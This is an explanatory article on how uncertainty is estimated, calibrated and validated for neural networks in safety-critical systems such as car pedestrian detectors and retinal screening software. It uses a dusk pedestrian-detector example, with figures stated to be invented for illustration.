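# Uncertainty quantification and validation of neural networks in safety-critical applications

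## What safety-critical use demands of a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function learned from examples instead of written as rules by a programmer. Cars use neural networks to find pedestrians in camera images, and clinics use them to look for disease in photographs of the retina. Both applications are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong output can lead to death, injury or serious damage. Uncertainty quantification means measuring how far to trust a network's output. Validation means showing that the system containing the network does what people need, safely, in its real conditions of use. Researchers often give safety as the reason for their work on uncertainty, but Aravantinos and Schlicht complain in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that these researchers seldom explain how their work improves safety.

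The example throughout is a pedestrian detector, a neural network in a car that determines from a camera image whether someone is in the road. In the example, it is dusk and a person in a dark coat steps off the kerb. The figures given for this detector are invented for illustration.

### From pixels to a score

The network receives the image as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds offsets and passes the results through a simple function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Each later layer does the same to the results of the layer before it. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with labels supplied by people and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

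The last layer produces one raw score for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For raw scores a₁, a₂ and so on, the softmax score of answer k is

$$v_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose someone is standing in the road, and the detector produces raw scores of 1.0 for "pedestrian", 0.5 for "cyclist" and 4.0 for "empty road". The softmax scores are then 0.046, 0.028 and 0.926. The last figure does not mean there is a 93% chance that the road is empty.

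The formula does not check the score against reality. Doubling all three raw scores would raise it from 0.926 to 0.997 with no new information about the street. Training also tends to push scores upwards. As Aravantinos and Schlicht point out, the labels put all the probability on one answer, so the algorithm rewards scores close to one. Even after a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training error by raising its confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) connects this effect with the overconfidence it reports.

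Unfamiliar inputs can make overconfidence worse, at least in theory. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling almost any input up far enough drives the softmax score of some class towards one. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and behaves as a linear function plus a constant inside each. A point moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the gaps between the raw scores grow with distance. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to camera images.

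*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) found that softmax scores are modestly successful in practice at spotting unfamiliar inputs. It attributed the failures less to extrapolation than to overlap, meaning that the network's last layers can represent an unfamiliar image much like a familiar one. Overlap is the more likely problem at dusk, when a dark coat may produce nearly the same internal values as a hedge.

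A network's score can be used as a probability only after someone has checked its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that newer image classifiers are underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by about nine percentage points on average and was mostly too low. The direction of the error therefore depends on the model, so a score of 0.93 alone could overstate or understate the chance that an answer is right.

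Calibration is an average, so a well-calibrated detector can still be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections at 90% confidence, 900 by day and 100 at dusk. If 837 of the daytime detections and 63 of the dusk detections are correct, 900 are correct in total and the detector is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level, even though it is right only 63% of the time at dusk.

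The uncertainty about the figure in the dark coat has two sources, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. In poor light, the coat and the hedge may produce the same pixels, and more images from the same camera will not separate them, though an infrared camera might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the training set had few dusk scenes, adding more will reduce this uncertainty.

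### How engineers state what they will tolerate

Safety engineers start with the whole vehicle or treatment. They list the hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, such as a car failing to brake for a person. They grade each hazard by the severity of the harm and set a tolerable rate for it. They then derive requirements for the system's components, including the neural network. Aravantinos and Schlicht call it impossible to "make a neural network safe" because safety belongs to the entire system.

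Aviation has the most explicit scale. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large aeroplanes, ties each grade of failure severity to an average probability per flight hour.

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
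| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the last figure to an overall aim of less than one accident in 10 million hours, shared among roughly 100 failure conditions that could each bring down a large aircraft. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. It treats the numbers as an aid to engineering judgement and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient.

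For road vehicles, the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 gives 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing an automated driving system to market. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in 300 million miles. Aviation's overall aim uses the same number but counts accidents instead of deaths. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. The first global rules for driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, set a qualitative standard. Performance must match or exceed that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

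Much medical equipment works on demand, so failures per use are a better measure than failures per hour. An adrenaline injector, for example, may sit in a bag for a year and then have to work once. *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends at most one failed injection in 100,000 attempts, which the manufacturer should show with 95% confidence. The agency associated one failure in 10,000 with unacceptable harm to patients, but feared that requiring one in a million would delay products or cause shortages.

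Medical networks have met far looser targets. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* tested software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The thresholds, fixed in advance, were 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) and 82.5% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The software reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it. It still missed about one diseased patient in eight. Presumably that is tolerable because the disease is slow and, unlike with the injector, a later examination can catch what this one missed.

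### The missing specification

These practices depend on a written specification. Verification shows that a system meets the specification. Validation checks whether the system does what is needed in real use, including whether the specification itself is wrong. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex aircraft system in every state, so it asks developers to define all the requirements, validate that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them.

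Such requirements exist for the car as a whole. Under the European regulation, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, at any vehicle speed up to 60 km/h. No such requirement exists for the network that detects the pedestrian. "Report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one" only restates the goal, since nobody can write down which arrangements of a million pixel values show a pedestrian. The labelled training images substitute for this definition, but they are only a sample of the images it would have to cover. Rueß and Burton (2022) conclude in *Safe AI* that certification's demand for a correct and complete specification before operation no longer fits learning systems in open environments.

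Checking a neural network part by part does not help much either. Engineers check cars and conventional programs this way because they know what a battery or a subroutine is for. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) observe in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that a network has no such meaningful parts, and that adding a redundant layer does not make it safer.

Neural network failures also have features of both random and systematic failures. Hardware fails at random, so engineers run it for a long time to estimate how often it fails. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same input produces the same error every time, so engineers fix them instead of estimating their rate, and standards prescribe a careful development process instead of a numerical failure rate. A network is software, but Aravantinos and Schlicht note that its output may change when a pedestrian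 in the image shifts very slightly. They argue that this resembles random failure closely enough to justify borrowing methods from hardware, such as detecting faults during operation. The analogy is limited because a network that has learned too little about dusk scenes will fail at dusk repeatedly, which is a systematic failure.

Engineers can specify the conditions, such as roads, weather or patients, in which a system is meant to work. This written set of conditions is called the operational design domain. Under the European regulation, the manufacturer sets this domain, and the conditions that the vehicle must recognise include time of day and light intensity. At the boundary of the domain, the car must stop itself safely. A manufacturer could therefore exclude dusk if the car can detect when dusk has begun.

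A system's failure rate depends on its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. A list of permitted conditions does not specify this profile, because it does not state how often each condition occurs. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at dusk. A delivery fleet that meets 2% of its pedestrians at dusk and the rest by day will miss about 3 in 10,000. An evening taxi fleet that meets 30% of them at dusk will miss about 31 in 10,000, even though both fleets use the same network under the same permitted conditions.

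A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data on which developers built or checked it. It can happen entirely inside the permitted domain. For example, a detector built on summer images is used in November, when dusk falls during the evening rush hour and headlights glare off wet tarmac.

### One doubtful output and the failure rate of the whole system

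How uncertain a single output is and how often the whole system fails are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second. Suppose that at dusk the detector gives each answer with 99% confidence and is perfectly calibrated on these scenes. One answer in 100 is then wrong, so a car that meets ten crossing pedestrians an hour will receive a wrong answer about once in ten hours. That is a million times as often as the European criterion allows for deaths. Even perfectly calibrated 99% confidence is therefore far too low if no other safeguard prevents a wrong answer from causing an accident.

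When a network misses a pedestrian in one image, there are usually other safeguards against a collision, such as later images, a radar, the brakes and the pedestrian's own reflexes. How much they help depends on whether they fail independently. If 30 successive images each carried an independent 1% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the person in all of them would be 1 in 10⁶⁰, which is unrealistically low. A coat that causes a miss in one image will probably cause one in the next, so the true chance could stay close to 1 in 100. The FAA's definition of a single failure allows for this by including any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other".

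Uncertainty estimates can still lower the failure rate if the system acts on them. Aravantinos and Schlicht treat them as fault detectors: the car slows when uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and engineers measure what share of the dangerous errors the threshold catches. If it catches 90 of every 100 such errors, the risk falls tenfold. However, a threshold of 90% confidence would not catch the "empty road" prediction, which had a confidence of 0.926.

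A system can also fail when the network makes no error. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared retinal screening software with ophthalmologists' examinations. The software's sensitivity and specificity were lower when the analysis included patients who received no result, either because they had no photograph or because the software could not analyse their photographs.

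### What might justify relying on a network

Engineers and researchers offer six main answers. A network can estimate its own uncertainty, so that the rest of the system can treat doubtful outputs with caution. Statistical methods can put a set or interval around any model's output and limit how often that set or interval misses the true value, without assuming the model is accurate. Mathematical proof can show that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined region. Testing and service records can put an upper limit on the failure rate if they cover enough representative operation. A runtime monitor, a component that checks the system during operation, can switch to a fallback, such as a simpler controller that stops the car. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators have moved towards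 the safety case. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the draft driverless rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation.

Three disputes affect all these answers. The first is whether uncertainty estimates hold up under distribution shift, when they are most needed. The second is whether a person who is supposed to step in can do so in time. The third is whether anyone can validate general-purpose systems, such as those built on large language models, for safety-critical use at all. Even the pedestrian detector, with one defined task and defined inputs and outputs, is hard to specify, and a general-purpose system can perform many tasks that nobody fixed in advance.

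## Networks that estimate their own uncertainty

A network that sometimes makes mistakes may still be safe to use if its output shows high uncertainty whenever a mistake is likely. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A diagnostic system could refer an uncertain case to a medical expert, and a car could warn its driver to take over in bad weather. A driverless car could slow down.

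The argument is strongest for a car that acts on probabilities rather than on the most likely answer. Suppose that failing to brake for a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. The car should then brake whenever the probability of a person exceeds about 1 in 1,000. In the dusk scene, the detector gave "empty road" a score of 0.926 and "pedestrian" only 0.046. If those scores were accurate probabilities, the car should brake, even though the network's most likely answer was wrong. Accurate probabilities would let the car act safely in many cases where that answer is wrong, and the methods below are attempts to obtain them.

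### Averaging over the networks that fit the data

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. Many other sets would fit the training images about equally well, and they may disagree about a dark coat at dusk. A Bayesian neural network takes all of them into account. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights that engineers choose before training. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give a posterior, a new distribution that favours weights that fit the data well. For a new image x, the prediction is an average over all possible weights w, each counted according to its posterior probability given the training data D:

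$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Suppose a network had only two possible sets of weights. Set A has posterior probability 0.7 and gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.1. Set B has posterior probability 0.3 and gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9. The average weighted by posterior probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, whereas using only set A would give 0.1.

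No computer can evaluate this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Trying every combination of ten values for each of a million weights would take 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ runs of the network. Practical methods approximate the integral with an average over a few networks or with a formula.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the exact answer. It treats the network's weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path using the slope, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. Over a long enough run, the ball visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The system then averages the predictions made with the weights recorded along the way.

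The method requires a great deal of computation, because each step along the path normally takes a pass through the whole training set. Variants that need less computation estimate the slope from small batches of data and add noise. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) describes these variants as successful for networks of moderate size. The full method serves mainly as a reference for judging the others. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) cite 2021 work by Izmailov and colleagues, which confirmed that approximations needing less computation often differ substantially from the full method.

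### Cheaper approximations around one solution

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that ordinary training can fit. Usually, each weight gets its own bell curve, with a mean and a width. Training adjusts the curves to minimise their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. Training does this by maximising an equivalent quantity that can be computed. This quantity is how well weights drawn from the curves fit the training data, minus how far the curves have moved from the prior. To make a prediction, the system draws perhaps 30 sets of weights, runs the network once with each and averages the results. Storing a mean and a width for each weight doubles the number of parameters, and Gillis and Trappenberg estimate that training takes about twice as much computation as for an ordinary network.

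The true posterior for a large network has many separate peaks, each representing a different way of fitting the data. The divergence heavily penalises curves that cover the improbable regions between peaks, so this method fits one peak, misses the others and therefore underestimates epistemic uncertainty. It also does not capture how weights compensate for one another, because it gives each weight its own independent curve.

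The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how sharply the training loss curves upward as the weights move away from their trained values. The flatter the loss, the more the weights could change and still fit the data about as well. The method therefore represents uncertainty about the weights as a bell curve centered on the trained values, with a variance equal to the inverse of the curvature.

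The table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has one entry for each pair of weights, so a network with 10 million weights would need 100 trillion entries. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) identifies computing the Hessian as the method's main difficulty and lists approximations that reduce the computation. The most practical versions treat only the last layer as uncertain. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, even this small change measurably reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks. These versions still describe a single peak and ignore uncertainty in the earlier layers. If those layers represent a dark coat and a hedge in much the same way, uncertainty about the last layer's weights will not reveal the confusion.

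Monte Carlo dropout is simpler still. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on, run the same image through the network several times and use the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. They showed that this amounts to variational inference with a very restricted distribution over the weights.

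Dropout adds no computation to training, and *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) points out that the network keeps the same number of parameters. However, each prediction requires many runs. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, 30 runs in sequence take 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about eight metres. The thinned networks are also similar to one another, so they stay around one peak of the posterior and their predictions tend to agree. The spread of these predictions also depends on the dropout rate, which engineers often choose for other reasons. Some variants learn the rate from the data, but *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) argues that their uncertainty still comes from removing information.

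### Ensembles and single-pass methods

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting weights. The system averages their predictions and uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 without a Bayesian justification. Fort and colleagues later explained its success by showing that networks with different starting weights end up at different peaks of the posterior distribution. An ensemble therefore samples several ways of fitting the data, whereas a variational network explores small variations on one.

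An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computation of one, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five. An ensemble also represents only the solutions that its training procedure reaches. If all five networks learn from the same summer images, they can have the same gaps and agree on a wrong answer.

Several methods are designed to produce an ensemble with the computing resources of one network, usually by sharing weights, but they tend to lose the disagreement that makes ensembles useful. For example, BatchEnsemble gives each member a small adjustment to a common set of weights, and Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that its members behaved almost identically. Snapshot ensembles save several versions of a network during a single training run, but these usually stay around the same peak.

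Distance-aware methods need only one run of one network. They measure how far a new input lies from the training data, using features from the network's later layers. This works only if inputs that differ in relevant ways also differ in their features. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, encourages this by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. It also replaces the usual last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data.

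Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class after training. If an image's features have low density under these distributions, the image is unfamiliar and epistemic uncertainty is high. The spread of the softmax scores indicates aleatoric uncertainty. A clear photograph of an animal absent from the training set should have low density under every distribution. A blurred shape that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist may have high density under one of them, with the softmax scores split between the two classes.

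Both methods need little more computation than an ordinary network to make a prediction. However, *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* points out that their estimates depend on the geometry of the learned features, and Pearce and colleagues found that overlapping features were behind many softmax failures. If the coat's features fall in the middle of those for hedges, the distance is small, so the estimated uncertainty is low. A single network also cannot show whether another network that fits the data equally well would give a different answer.

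### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Once a method has produced several predictions for the same image, engineers need to summarise them. The common measure is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and highest when the answers are equally likely. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

An even choice between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. For M members with predictions p₁ to p_M, here meaning whole sets of probabilities, and an average prediction p̄, total entropy splits into two parts:

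$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The average member entropy is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty because it measures the uncertainty within individual members' predictions. The remainder, I, is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is how much learning which member is right would reveal about the answer.

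The table shows this calculation for three pairs of networks that classify inputs as "pedestrian" or "empty road". Each pair's average prediction is (0.5, 0.5).

| Predictions of the two members | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
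| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When the members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each assigns a high probability to a different class. This suggests a gap in the training data, which more dusk images might fill. When both predict (0.5, 0.5), the predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous, so a second sensor would be more useful. A weakness of mutual information is that it is almost zero for predictions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), even though the members give the higher probability to opposite classes. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Wimmer and colleagues with the criticism that the measure can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when the members' predictions are uncertain in different ways.

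For numerical outputs, such as the distance to a pedestrian, variance replaces entropy. Suppose two ensemble members estimate 20 and 30 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The average of their variances is 1 and the variance of their estimates is 25, so 25 of the total variance of 26 is epistemic. If both members instead estimated 25 metres with a standard deviation of 5.1 metres, the total would be about the same, but none of it would be epistemic.

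### Disputes over the split

Whether uncertainty is labeled aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on what the engineers measure. The confusion between coat and hedge, for example, may stop being aleatoric once the car has an infrared camera. More generally, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that people call irreducible. However, according to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), an extra feature can separate the classes but leave more empty space between the training examples, so aleatoric uncertainty falls while epistemic uncertainty rises.

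The choice of model has a similar effect. A model that can draw only straight boundaries between classes will keep making errors if the true boundary is curved, however much data it receives. Some researchers call this remaining error aleatoric because more data will not remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better model would. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats fundamental physics as an exception to this dependence on such choices, since standard quantum mechanics treats some randomness as built into nature, but the exception does not cover a hedge that resembles a coat.

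Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also contradict each other. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* considers a model that has ruled out every possibility except two, one in which the answer is certainly yes and one in which it is certainly no. The model's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if defined by how many remain.

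*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that uncertainty can be epistemic by the standard measure, mutual information, but not by the standard definition, which requires that more training data would reduce it. Suppose all the training data come from daytime, when the labels are random coin flips. At dusk, a hidden switch determines the label, but the switch has no effect by day. Before any dusk example is observed, a dusk label has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it mutual information, because knowing the switch's position would settle the label. A million more daytime examples would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single dusk example would remove it.

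One defence is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, wherever it comes from. Young replies that this gives up the original definition, and that practical systems that respond to epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind would still fail. For example, driving another million miles by day may not reduce the pedestrian detector's uncertainty at dusk at all.

A more practical objection is that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates often rise and fall together. ICLR Blogposts cites tests of twelve methods by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the rank correlation between the two was between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task that should favour the epistemic ones.

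Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, traced part of the problem to arithmetic. If five members are each completely certain of one of two answers, average member entropy is zero, and total entropy can only be 0 bits if all five agree, 0.72 bits if they split 4–1, or 0.97 bits if they split 3–2. The constraint remains when members are nearly certain, and it links the two estimates whenever average member entropy is at most 1/N bits for N members, or 0.2 bits for five. At very high confidence, it forces the aleatoric estimate to be the larger of the two.

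Larger networks tend to be more confident. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters and found that the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest. Accuracy and the detection of image classes withheld from training both improved as the networks grew, so the uncertainty scores were no less useful even though the epistemic share fell. Adding members to the ensemble raised that share but required more computation.

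Errors shared by all ensemble members are a greater concern for safety. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* argues that such bias makes the methods overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. If every member lacks the capacity to tell coats from hedges, all of them will report an even chance of each. Because they agree, their uncertainty is attributed to ambiguity in the scene rather than to the fault in the model.

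Defenders of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty answer that its alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" (Sale and colleagues, quoted in Alamri, Caprio and Brown, *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, 2026). One alternative framework measures how much the members' probabilities for each answer vary. If two members give the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total variance for each answer is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this approach because it avoids several formal objections to mutual information.

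*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks of mutual information but still uses it, citing its practical success in choosing which examples to label and in detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested a model with separate components for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Its epistemic estimate tracked prediction errors, and its aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguity in the inputs. This is evidence that a model designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty can do so, at least on the data tested.

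*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes defining uncertainty in terms of the decision to be made. An engineer first specifies the loss from each possible mistake. Uncertainty is then the expected loss, under the model, of the best available action, and its reducible part is how much further data would lower that loss. On this account, mutual information is only an estimate of the reducible part, and it can be far off. Alamri and colleagues extend the idea and show that several rival measures follow from different choices of loss and model.

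This debate has little effect on whether a car should brake at a given moment, because that decision depends on the averaged probability of a pedestrian, which is the same however the uncertainty is divided. The division matters more to engineers who use it to choose new training data or a new sensor, and they can test whether it leads to the right choice.

### Checking stated confidence against results

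Whatever method produces a probability, engineers have to compare it with outcomes. The most common summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of all N answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

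Suppose a detector gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 answers with 70% confidence, of which 75% are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points in each group, so the calibration error is 0.05. If an engineer puts all 1,000 answers in one bin, average confidence is 85% and accuracy is 84%, so the error falls to 0.01 even though the detector has not changed. Published calibration errors are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same bins.

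A detector can also have a low calibration error without being useful. If half of all images contain a pedestrian, a program that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated without using the image. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem by giving each prediction a penalty that depends on the outcome. A rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one.

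The two usual examples are the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. For a choice between two answers, if the true probability of a pedestrian is p and the network reports q, the average Brier score is

$$2(p-q)^2 + 2p(1-p)$$

Only the term 2(p−q)² depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. The other term is the penalty that remains even then. The program that always outputs 50% scores 0.5. A calibrated detector that outputs 90% for half the images and 10% for the rest scores 0.18, which is better because it tells the images apart. Simple distance from the outcome would not be a proper rule, because if the true probability were 70%, a network could lower its average distance by reporting 100%.

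Calibrating numerical predictions is less settled. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, compared 13 calibration measures on 26 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting assessments of the same results, so a developer could pick whichever measure made a system look good. One simple measure counts how often the true value falls inside the predicted interval, and a developer can improve the score by widening the intervals. The expected normalised calibration error, which compares predicted uncertainty with the actual size of the errors, was among the most dependable measures in the comparison.

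Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a classifier's confidence. It divides all the raw scores, also called logits, by a single number T before applying softmax:

$$v_k = \frac{e^{a_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the highest confidence is about 0.997 at temperature T = 0.5, 0.94 at T = 1 and 0.74 at T = 2. Engineers choose T by minimising the log score on labelled examples held out of training. Changing T doesn't affect accuracy because the order of the answers stays the same.

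The method corrects average confidence but adds no information about any particular image. At T = 2, the detector's "empty road" score in the dusk scene would drop from 0.926 to 0.716, so a 90% threshold would flag the mistake. The same threshold would also flag every correct answer with the same raw scores.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues established temperature scaling as a standard remedy for overconfidence, which they found in the networks they tested. Their finding of overconfidence is a poor guide to current networks, which are often better calibrated without correction than the older ones behind much of this research, according to Gillis and Trappenberg. Where newer classifiers tend to be underconfident, as Hekler and colleagues found, the right temperature is below 1. Choosing T = 2 on the assumption of overconfidence would worsen the calibration of such a network.

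Safety-critical decisions also depend on small probabilities, which average measures barely test. The braking rule described earlier requires the car to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pedestrian from a 1 in 10,000 chance. Among 10,000 images with a stated probability of 1 in 1,000, an engineer should expect about ten to contain a pedestrian. If 30 did, the calibration error for those images would be only 0.002, but the danger would be three times as great as stated.

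### Which methods work best, and at what cost

Gillis and Trappenberg compared the main methods by the computation they require and graded their calibration against that of deep ensembles. The table gives computation as a multiple of what one ordinary network requires, where M is the number of ensemble members and S is the number of random runs per prediction. The grades combine results from studies with different networks and data, some of them under distribution shift, so they give only a rough ranking.

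| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Calibration grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 2 | S | Medium |
| Monte Carlo sampling, including Hamiltonian | High | S | Medium |
| Laplace, last layer only | None beyond the trained network, apart from computing the Hessian | About 1 | Medium |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | S | Medium |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | High |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | About 1 | Low |
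| SNGP | 1, plus spectral normalisation | 1 | Medium to high |
| DDU and similar methods | 1, plus regularisation | 1 | Medium to high |

Deep ensembles rank highest, and several independent benchmarks support that ranking. Monte Carlo sampling is the most faithful to the Bayesian integral but, perhaps surprisingly, earns only a medium grade. Even an exact average is limited by the quality of the prior and the model, and sampling at this scale is rarely exact.

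Ensembles have a smaller advantage on data like the training data than the grades suggest. The survey cites Ashukha and colleagues, who found that common measures overstate the gains unless researchers first calibrate the methods they compare. It also cites Rahaman and Thiery, who found that the advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated, and Abe and colleagues, who recovered much of the benefit with less computation. One network with temperature scaling is therefore a serious alternative to an ensemble of five on such data. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation, and benchmarks that omit it overstate the advantage of more computationally demanding methods.

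Averaging the members' predictions in an ensemble can worsen calibration for some newer networks. An ensemble's top confidence can never exceed the average of its members' top confidences, and it falls below that average whenever the members favour different answers. Averaging also usually improves accuracy. Together, these effects help calibration when the members are overconfident, but they widen the gap between confidence and accuracy when the members are already underconfident. Engineers who build an ensemble from such networks should therefore calibrate the averaged output, not just each member.

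Single-pass methods are the most attractive when a prediction must arrive within milliseconds, because SNGP and DDU perform nearly as well as an ensemble while using about as much computation as one network. Their results vary with the network's architecture and training, however, so a good result on one detector may not carry over to another. Gillis and Trappenberg suggest combining approaches, for example in a small ensemble of SNGP networks, but report that nobody has yet evaluated such hybrids systematically.

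## Statistical bounds that do not depend on trusting the model

Conformal prediction treats the network as a black box, whereas the methods in the previous section rely on the network's own estimates of its uncertainty, which can be wrong. Engineers run the trained network on labelled cases kept out of training, record how large its errors are, and widen its later answers by a margin that would have covered most of those errors. The output is a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or empty road", or an interval, such as 20 to 28 metres.

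The engineers choose a tolerable error rate α. For a new input X with true answer Y, the prediction set C(X) then satisfies

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The probability on the left is the coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that this bound holds however inaccurate the network is and however few calibration cases there are. It requires the new case to come from the same source as the calibration cases.

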